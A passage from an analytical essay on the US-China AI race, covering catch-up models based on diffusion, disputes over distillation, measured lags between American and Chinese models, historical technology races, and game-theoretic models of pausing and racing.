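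The last row also shows that forecasting from a measured lag can mislead. The follower has reached the level that the leader passed five months earlier, but in the model it finishes about ten months after the leader, rather than the five that the lag would suggest. The leader covered the final stretch with its own fast research, helped by very capable AI, and the follower can't repeat that. A follower that retraced the leader's path six months late would be slightly further behind in month 18 but would finish in month 24, about four months earlier than this one.

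Part of the ten months arises because the scale ends at 1, whereas a real leader would presumably keep improving and give the follower more to copy. Even so, under this rule, the lag we measure today and the lag at TAI can differ by a factor of two without any change in policy or luck.

### More chips, less time

If both countries agree to pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower's catch-up time still falls. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts later can do research faster. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, which doubles research speed.

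| When the follower secretly restarts | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months |
| After 6 months | 10.3 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 18 months | 7.1 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. Doubling a halves u and cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling a again cuts the time to 5.1 months.

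An inspection regime that is fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme, they would find one started at the beginning of the pause with two months to spare. If the programme started a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found it.

Gan adds a game in which the two governments decide whether the monitoring is worth its cost. A shorter catch-up time calls for more intensive monitoring. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. That date depends on made-up values for survival, control and the cost of inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement.

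The catch-up time also depends on how much the follower copies. With the same six-month lag, lowering diffusion's initial share from 81% to 41% and raising the follower's own research to compensate cuts the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 7.6. With no diffusion, it is 6 months. A leader considering a pause therefore has more time if its rival copies heavily, even when the lag is the same.

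If the follower can't make up for lost diffusion with its own research, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5. Because the two cuts differ in size, these results don't show that guarding models works better than restricting chips. In the simple version of the model, the same small percentage cut to diffusion or research speed has about the same effect when the catch-up time is twice the lag.

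Gan also estimates how different ways of slowing down change the risk of catastrophe, assuming a 75% risk from the leader alone at full speed. With the follower racing too, the total is 80%. A 12-month American pause spent on safety research lowers the total to 29%, but a monthly ceiling on risk raises it to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader near the top of the scale, which lets the follower catch up with a very capable and less safe system.

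All of these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower instead continues until it also finishes, the risk is 94% with the pause and 99% with the race, so most of the pause's benefit depends on that assumption.

### How the leader's knowledge gets out

Much of the leader's knowledge leaks in ordinary ways. The AI Futures Project says a competitor can learn a lot about a model by talking to it or by reading its papers and documentation. Companies also hire each other's top researchers and question them about what they know. The project thinks governments could stop some of this, but that a severe crackdown would slow the leader too, since many researchers would quit if they had to live on a military base without phones.

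The follower can also steal the leader's secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with few chips to stay close to its richer rivals: find better algorithms and data than they have, replicate their innovations, or train on the outputs of their models. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking them. This supports the form of Gan's equation, in which copying brings the follower closer to the leader but can't put it ahead.

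The assumption that the diffusion rate is constant is more doubtful. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeated pattern in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how it was done and replicate it. It finds that the time open models, which anyone can download, take to catch up has halved with each generation. If this reflects faster copying, δ has been rising and a model with a fixed δ overstates future catch-up times. But open models could also be improving because their developers are better at research, which would raise *a* instead of δ.

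Knowledge also flows from China to the United States through open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. If the leader's research also benefits from Chinese work, a Chinese slowdown would slow the United States somewhat. Gan's model omits this effect because its diffusion runs only from the leader to the follower.

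### The dispute over distillation

The most contested channel is distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

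On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the agencies allege DeepSeek used distillation to train its R1 model and Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

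China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026). In July, its Ministry of Commerce had already answered similar charges about Kimi K3 (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry said that there was no actual evidence for the charges, that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that the American side was ignoring how soon Chinese models come out after American ones.

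The timing of releases doesn't help the ministry or Washington much, because fast copying and strong independent research both lead to short intervals.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each government has an interest in its own answer, as do the American companies that have made many of the accusations.

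The technical evidence suggests that how much distillation helps varies between Chinese companies. In February 2026, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined figures on Chinese use of Claude and judged that DeepSeek's use would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude and MiniMax had more than 13 million, many of them aimed at coding and using software tools. These figures cover only one American company's models and predate the campaigns that the September advisory describes for Kimi K3.

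*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded when it succeeds. The paper was written at Zyphra, an American developer that also distils other companies' models. If its argument is right, a Chinese company can't reach the frontier just by collecting answers from Claude, because it also needs the chips to run the later training.

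Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, also argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong, who used distillation themselves, had warned that too much of it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Settling this argument would not determine Gan's diffusion share, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Distillation could account for a small part of China's progress while published methods and hiring account for a large part. The advances in algorithms and model design that the two people mentioned to Reuters could be Chinese discoveries or American ideas that Chinese engineers read about and improved.

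### Limits of the model

Nobody has measured the diffusion share. Gan acknowledges this and describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of either country's capabilities. The 18-month period and the 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Lengthening the period to 36 months hardly changes the diffusion share, which becomes 82%, or the catch-up time after two years of a pause, which becomes 5.8 months. But this test keeps the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, and those inputs matter most for the diffusion share.

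The equation also adds the follower's own research to diffusion, as if the follower could use what it copies without any research capacity. In the model, a country with no chips would still close about a tenth of the gap every month. If copying provides a starting point for expensive training, the two terms should partly multiply. Chip controls would then reduce both what the follower gains from American work and what it discovers itself, so they would be more effective than the model implies.

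Finally, the model is deterministic. It produces one date for the follower for each plan the leader follows, so the leader always finishes first when both countries go at full speed. To get a probability, a forecaster would have to draw the lag and the catch-up time from distributions and run the model many times.

Even the project's range for the lag, 4 to 8 months, is wide enough to change which country ends up ahead. In the simple version with a 12-month catch-up time, if the leader cuts its speed to 30% and keeps it there, it stays ahead indefinitely when the lag is 4 or 6 months. When the lag is 8 months, the follower does more of its own research and takes the lead after about two years.

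## Evidence on how long the lag is and how steady it has been

All of these rules require an estimate of the lag, and most also require an estimate of how much it varies. The lag can be measured as the number of months between the release of a record-setting American model and the release of the first Chinese model that scored as high. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, so the lag at that level of capability was 14 months.

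Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far, finds the latest American record that was no more than a point higher, and counts the time since that record. From 2023 to the end of 2025, China trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

The daily figure rises slowly and drops suddenly. In July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, which put China four months behind. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba then released several more models, but all scored about the same as Qwen3. By the end of December, none had matched OpenAI's o3 from April, and the lag had grown to about nine months.

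The next table gives the lag behind GPT-4 and behind each American model that raised the record by at least a point after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A Chinese model counts as catching up only if it scores at least as high, with no one-point allowance. The scores are Epoch AI's, except the preliminary one for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01.

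| American record | Released | First Chinese match | Released | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not named | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 (July version) | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 (July version) | July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
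| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.9 |

The mean lag is 7.9 months, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Without GPT-4 they fall to 6.8 and 2.3. The mean is probably a little too low, because the table leaves out American records that no Chinese model had matched by July 2026, and some of those may turn out to have long lags.

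Epoch AI has also measured how far open models trail closed ones, and found an average lag of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. This is close to a US-China comparison, because the leading open models are nearly all Chinese and the leading American models are closed. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report contains the same figure.

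Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a generous definition of a match. Epoch AI rescored the models many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as a match if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the reruns. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

### What government evaluators found

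The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated capability with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has one capability level and each task one difficulty level, and

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

The method finds the levels that best fit all the results together, in this case from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This lets evaluators compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It placed DeepSeek V4 close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

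DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that developers couldn't have trained on. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but choosing the tests in advance leaves less room for bias. Epoch AI's index also supports CAISI's figure, since the first Chinese model to match GPT-5 on it came out in the same week as DeepSeek V4.

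In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese models with those of older American ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened. AISI's broader *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months for open models, based on other organisations' data.

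### Why a 2.7% gap can be eight months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the American lead was 2.7% in March and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag came only weeks later.

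The two findings are compatible because the AI Index measures a capability gap on one date, while CAISI measures a lag in time. The AI Index's ratings come from the website Arena and show how often people choose one model's answers over another's.

A percentage difference in such ratings has little meaning even as a measure of capability. In July, Kimi K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. That is a lead of 2.9%, and under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Kimi K3's work in about 57% of comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage lead would shrink to 1.8%, but people would still prefer Kimi K3's work just as often.

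To convert a score gap into months, a forecaster has to know how fast the leader's scores have been rising:

Lag in months = score gap / points the leader gains per month

In mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, 157.7, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2, a gap of 9.5 points, or 6%. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the gap equals 8.1 months of progress. The dates of the scores give almost the same lag, because the last American record below Kimi K2.5's score was eight months old. At 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, the same gap would equal 19 months.

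A 2.7% gap on Epoch AI's scale would be 4.3 points, or between three and four months. Arena's 2.7% gap could represent a longer or shorter time, depending on how fast Arena's ratings rise.

Bloomberg Intelligence also reports the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. If that trend continued, China would lead within months, but the percentage gap also shrinks when tests become too easy to separate the best models.

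In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but trailed by 33 points on abstract puzzles, 34 on translating software between programming languages and 39 on hacking challenges. Someone who averaged only the mathematics scores would conclude that the two models were nearly tied.

### What the tests miss

The measured lag depends on the starting date, because laboratories don't release every model as soon as it works. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 with restricted access, and in June it publicly released Fable 5, which has about the same score. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027. The lag would then be 12 months from first staff access, 11 from the announcement, or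 9 from Fable 5's release.

Chinese laboratories may hold models back too. If they wait as long as the Americans, the delays cancel out. But scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, perhaps by a month, and suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had much stronger models they had not released. If so, the gap between public releases understates the lag.

Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. That also makes the measured lag too short. However, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it probably underrated them slightly, which would make the lag look too long.

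The scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. At the bottom of that range, the latest American record it had matched was eight months old, and at the top, a little over four months old. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as it gets new results. DeepSeek-V3.2 was two points behind o3 in Epoch's earlier data but less than one point behind in later data, which counts as a match under the one-point rule.

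The thousand or so daily measurements over three years provide far less evidence than their number suggests. All seven lags in the table come from six Chinese releases. Moonshot made the last three, so the table's evidence for 2026 covers only one company.

### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that America's commanding lead was gone. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. In his view, the release had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models trail by six to eight months.

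The benchmark results Moonshot published seemed to support this. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and almost none tested advanced mathematics. Other measures gave very different lags.

| Measure | Kimi K3's position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Ahead of every American model tested |
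| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch AI's index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Still behind a seven-month-old model |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding problems. scaling01 regards it as a good measure of everyday usefulness but not of general capability, and prefers Epoch AI's index because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

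Government testers also found a wide gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models 28.5. On 41 tasks exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months.

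Timing also partly explains the excitement in July. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index soon after its release. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models. A follower looks closest on the day it releases a model, so a forecast should not rely on a lag measured on that day alone.

Kimi K3 was a strong model, but its lag on the broadest index was within the range seen since 2023. Someone who expected a lag of seven or eight months, with a standard deviation of three or four, should not have been very surprised by five months.

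### Random walk, stable lag or trend

A straight line fitted to the seven lags in the table falls by 1.3 months a year, which would close an eight-month lag in about six years. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of about six months a year to a rise of almost four months. Without GPT-4, the line rises by 3.1 months a year, so whether China appears to be catching up or falling behind depends on a single observation.

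Choosing another index can also reverse the result. scaling01 fitted trends to both countries' scores on two indexes and predicted that China would overtake the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's index.

The figures from autumn 2026 don't resolve this. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the lag was two or three years, and that it had since shrunk to two or three months. His earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which the lag never exceeded 14 months. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. China was already that far behind in late 2025, so a nine-month lag would not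 by itself show that the new measures were working.

If the lag follows a random walk, the table gives a rough estimate of the size of its yearly shocks:

σ² = average of (change in lag)² / (years between the two matches)

Counting the two matches in July 2025 as a single lag of 5.5 months gives a σ of 5.9 months. This is close to the half-year shock used earlier as an illustration, but most of it comes from the drop after GPT-4. Without that drop, σ is 3.1 months. Errors in the scores also look like movements in the lag, so both estimates of σ are probably too high.

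A stable lag fits the data about as well. Since January 2025, every lag in the table has been between 3.8 and 9.4 months. But with shocks of three months, the standard deviation after two years is 4.2 months for a random walk and 2.8 months for a lag that returns to its average at the rate assumed earlier. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty about Kimi K3's lag alone. Telling the two rules apart would take many more years of data, and TAI may arrive first.

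### Bombs, rockets and GPT-3

Older technology races provide some evidence about how much lags can vary. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when various countries achieved six strategic technologies. The next table shows how long the Soviet Union or the United States took to match the other in each one. It uses the first successful test or launch, except for multiple-warhead missiles, where it uses deployment.

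| Technology | First | Second | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 |
| Intercontinental missile | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 |
| Human in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 |
| Multiple-warhead missile | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | About 60 |

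The average lag across the six races is 23 months, with a standard deviation of 25. For the AI lags, the standard deviation is less than half the mean. Each country won three of the six races, so being first with the atomic bomb was a poor guide to who would be first with a satellite. Today's American lead may likewise be a poor guide to who will first reach a milestone that depends on different skills or resources.

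The atomic bomb also shows how badly a government can misjudge a lag. In 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, which implied a lag of eight years. The actual lag was about four years, partly because spies had given the Soviet Union the American design.

For the hydrogen bomb, the lag depends on the definition. It is 9 months if the Soviet device of August 1953 counts, but that device got only a small part of its power from fusion and used a different design from the American one. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like America's in November 1955, which makes the lag 37 months. It dropped that bomb from an aircraft, which the United States did not do with a hydrogen bomb until May 1956, so by that measure the Soviet Union was six months ahead. "First to TAI" could be just as ambiguous.

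The nuclear lags may not transfer directly to AI. The Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce plutonium, and it couldn't buy access to an American bomb. A Chinese developer can use an American model within days of its release, which should make AI lags shorter. But the Soviet Union ran a crash programme, while China may not be racing as hard as it could, which could make AI lags longer.

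Bostrom's list is also limited because the table above compares the two countries that turned out to be the closest competitors, while anyone forecasting China's lag has to choose the follower in advance. A country that looks like the main rival can turn out to be much further behind. China tested an atomic bomb 19 years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb 15 years after. It launched a satellite 13 years after the Soviet Union and a person 42 years after.

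Ben Cottier's 2022 study for the think tank Rethink Priorities is a closer comparison. It covers how other developers matched GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind had trained a comparable model, Gopher, by December 2020 but didn't announce it until a year later. Meta released a comparable model that researchers could download in May 2022. So the lag was 7 months to train a comparable model, 18 months to announce one and 23 months to release one for researchers to download.

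Most of these developers weren't from rival states, and DeepMind and Meta had plenty of chips. Many laboratories also didn't yet believe that very large language models were worth the cost. That source of delay disappeared once everyone wanted one, which may help explain why China took 14 months to match GPT-4 but only four to match o1-mini. Forecasters should be cautious about using lags from before the race began in earnest.

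### Numbers for a lag model

For TAI in the very near future, a mean lag of eight months is a reasonable starting point. The standard deviation should be larger than the 3.4 months in the table. With seven observations, the mean itself is uncertain by about 1.3 months. Unreleased models and the choice of tests could easily add another three, though that figure is a judgment. If these errors are independent, their variances add:

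√(3.4² + 1.3² + 3²) = 4.7 months

Rounded to five months, this gives the leader a 95% chance of being first. The lag has about a one-in-five chance of being longer than a year, and the same chance of being shorter than three or four months.

A forecaster who accepts the random walk should add its variance for later dates. The table uses the two estimates of the yearly shock, rounded to three and six months.

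| Leader's arrival | Leader first, three-month shocks | Leader first, six-month shocks |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 91% | 85% |
| In 4 years | 85% | 73% |
| In 9 years | 78% | 67% |

A forecaster who believes the lag is stable would stay close to 95% throughout. One who expects it to grow or shrink would need evidence about chips or talent, because there are too few past lags to establish a trend. The Cold War lags also suggest that very long and very short lags are more common than a bell curve implies.

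All of these figures come from a period when both countries were developing AI as fast as they could. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers considering a slowdown should instead ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

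## Whether a delay chosen by the leader also delays the follower

The size of the gap after an American slowdown depends on what China would do in the meantime, which the rule that adds a lag to the leader's date doesn't take into account. Suppose the US would reach TAI in 12 months at full speed, with China six months behind. If TAI turns out to need three more years of work, the rule moves the dates to months 48 and 54. That is reasonable, because the harder problem holds up both countries. But if the US simply decides to wait three years, the rule still moves China's date to month 54, even though nothing has happened to China's chips, researchers or plans.

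The rule fails when the leader delays on purpose, because it treats the leader's arrival date as evidence of how hard TAI is, and a deliberate delay isn't evidence of difficulty.

### Adding the decision to the model

The fix is to model shared difficulty, each country's effort and diffusion separately. Difficulty is the work left before TAI, measured here in months of progress at the leader's full speed. A discovery about difficulty changes the work left for both countries, while a decision to wait sets only the leader's speed to zero. The follower's speed is given by Gan's simple equation, which adds a share of the gap to the speed of the follower's own research. With a six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's speed, and diffusion closes 13% of the gap each month.

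| What happens | Leader arrives | Follower arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue at full speed | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| TAI needs three more years of work | Month 48 | Month 54 |
| Leader waits three years, follower never relied on copying | Month 48 | Month 18 |
| Leader waits three years, follower relied heavily on copying | Month 48 | Month 52 |
| The same, but the follower doubles its own research | Month 48 | Month 38 |
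| The same, but the follower triples its own research | Month 48 | Month 26 |

If the follower copies heavily and doesn't respond, the lag rule happens to be nearly right. The follower passes the halted leader after a year, but then has nobody to copy. In the next two years it does less than five months' worth of the remaining work, and the leader restarts and retakes the lead. But if the follower doubles its own research, that is enough for it to win by ten months.

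That doubling might happen without any decision in Beijing. These speeds are constant, whereas Gan assumes that growing chip supplies double research speed every year. If the follower's own research grew that fast during the wait, it would reach TAI in about month 28. The leader still finishes first in Gan's example of a three-year halt, but the follower in that example does less independent research and has further to go.

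For shorter delays, a forecaster can summarise all this in one number, the share of the leader's chosen delay that passes through to the follower. Call it κ, and the chosen delay d:

Mean lag after the delay = original lag − (1 − κ)·d

The lag rule assumes that κ is 1. If the follower carries on as before, κ is 0, and if the delay makes the follower arrive earlier than it otherwise would, κ is negative. The table uses the earlier estimate for the near future, a mean lag of eight months with a standard deviation of five months.

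| Share of the delay passed on | Leader first, 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 84% | 66% |
| 0 | 84% | 66% | 21% |
| −0.25 | 80% | 54% | 8% |

A three-month delay is fairly safe whatever China does. With a year's delay, the leader's chance of being first ranges from 8% to 95%, depending only on how China responds. A forecaster who accidentally leaves κ at 1 therefore excludes the main risk of the policy.

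A leader's delay can also slow the follower even when the follower does more research. In the three-year example, the follower triples its research and reaches TAI in month 26, eight months later than if the leader had kept going and given it more to copy. The leader waits so long that it loses the race, but κ is still positive, at about 0.2.

### Three guesses about China

Critics of a pause mostly assume that China would keep its pace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it is weak evidence about how China would respond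 to an American pause, because Wu announced it when the United States hadn't paused.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he does want to slow down. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That position doesn't require China to restrain itself, provided that the delay is shorter than the lead.

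The opposite guess is that China would slow down, either because it had less to copy or because it had less to fear. niplav's 2024 model assumed that China would take four years longer to build TAI if the United States didn't race. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* supports the idea that fear matters, although it discusses an American success, not a pause. It predicts that if the United States demonstrated AGI, Xi Jinping would declare a national emergency and China would start racing in earnest, knowing that AGI was possible and having much more to imitate. If so, an American delay would also postpone the demonstration that sets China racing.

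niplav's model still gave China first place whenever the United States chose not to race. A reader objected that this seemed wrong, since each side goes faster when the other does and there was a good chance that China would slow down too. niplav agreed that the United States could go more slowly and still have a better than even chance of being first, but didn't know how to express this in the model. The reader suggested just adding a probability that the United States wins without racing.

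The original conclusion that racing beats not racing depended partly on assuming that a slower United States had no chance of being first. niplav assumed that not racing would cut the risk from Chinese TAI by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. If it also cut the American risk by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%, a slower American win would be worth 0.925 × 0.95 = 0.879. Not racing would then be better than racing if the United States kept about a 20% chance of being first. With the linked dates, which make racing more attractive, it would need about a 63% chance.

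*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. The project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it can't rely on that lead as Amodei does.

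The third guess is that China would speed up to take advantage of the delay. A government that thinks it can't win may not bother with a crash programme, but an American pause could make one worthwhile. Race models are mostly about when a follower would take such an opportunity.

### Why a follower might cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which caution slows a team down. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution builds the AI, and the winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

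Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader takes precaution s. The follower can win by cutting its own precaution to just below s − Δ, which is worth s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s·(1 − e). It prefers to cut corners and win if

s − Δ > s·(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore take precautions only up to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. This result depends on precautions slowing a team down and on the follower being free to drop its own. Each side also chooses only once in the model, so the result can't show how a follower would react over several months to a leader that had stopped.

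*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* narrows the choice to racing or pausing and makes the winner uncertain. If both countries do the same thing, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty, which includes doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. A country that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in capability. If it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for a race where the loser gets nothing. The harm from a catastrophe is measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

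| Gap | Uncertainty | Leader's chance if both do the same | Leader's chance if only the follower races | Cost at which the follower joins a pause | Cost at which the leader pauses even alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | 38% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 88% | 62% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 56% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

In the middle row, if both countries think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races, which the paper calls "Subversion". A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing. Racing more than triples the follower's chance of winning in that row, from 12% to 38%. With the smaller gap, racing raises it from 27% to 62%. The follower adds to the danger only if it wins, so a country with little chance of winning has little reason to hold back.

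The follower's response depends on the assumption that only the winner's caution matters. The paper includes the caveat that a losing country would also add to the danger if it carried on and built its own system. A pause in this model is a fixed handicap, so a week's delay and a three-year halt would put the leader at the same disadvantage.

### Whether a shared danger restrains both sides

Much of the disagreement between the other models is about whether fear of a catastrophe can hold a rival back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give two equal countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The winner receives A and the loser B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. If either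 accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. The result depends on which is larger:

(0.5 − x)·(A − B) or c

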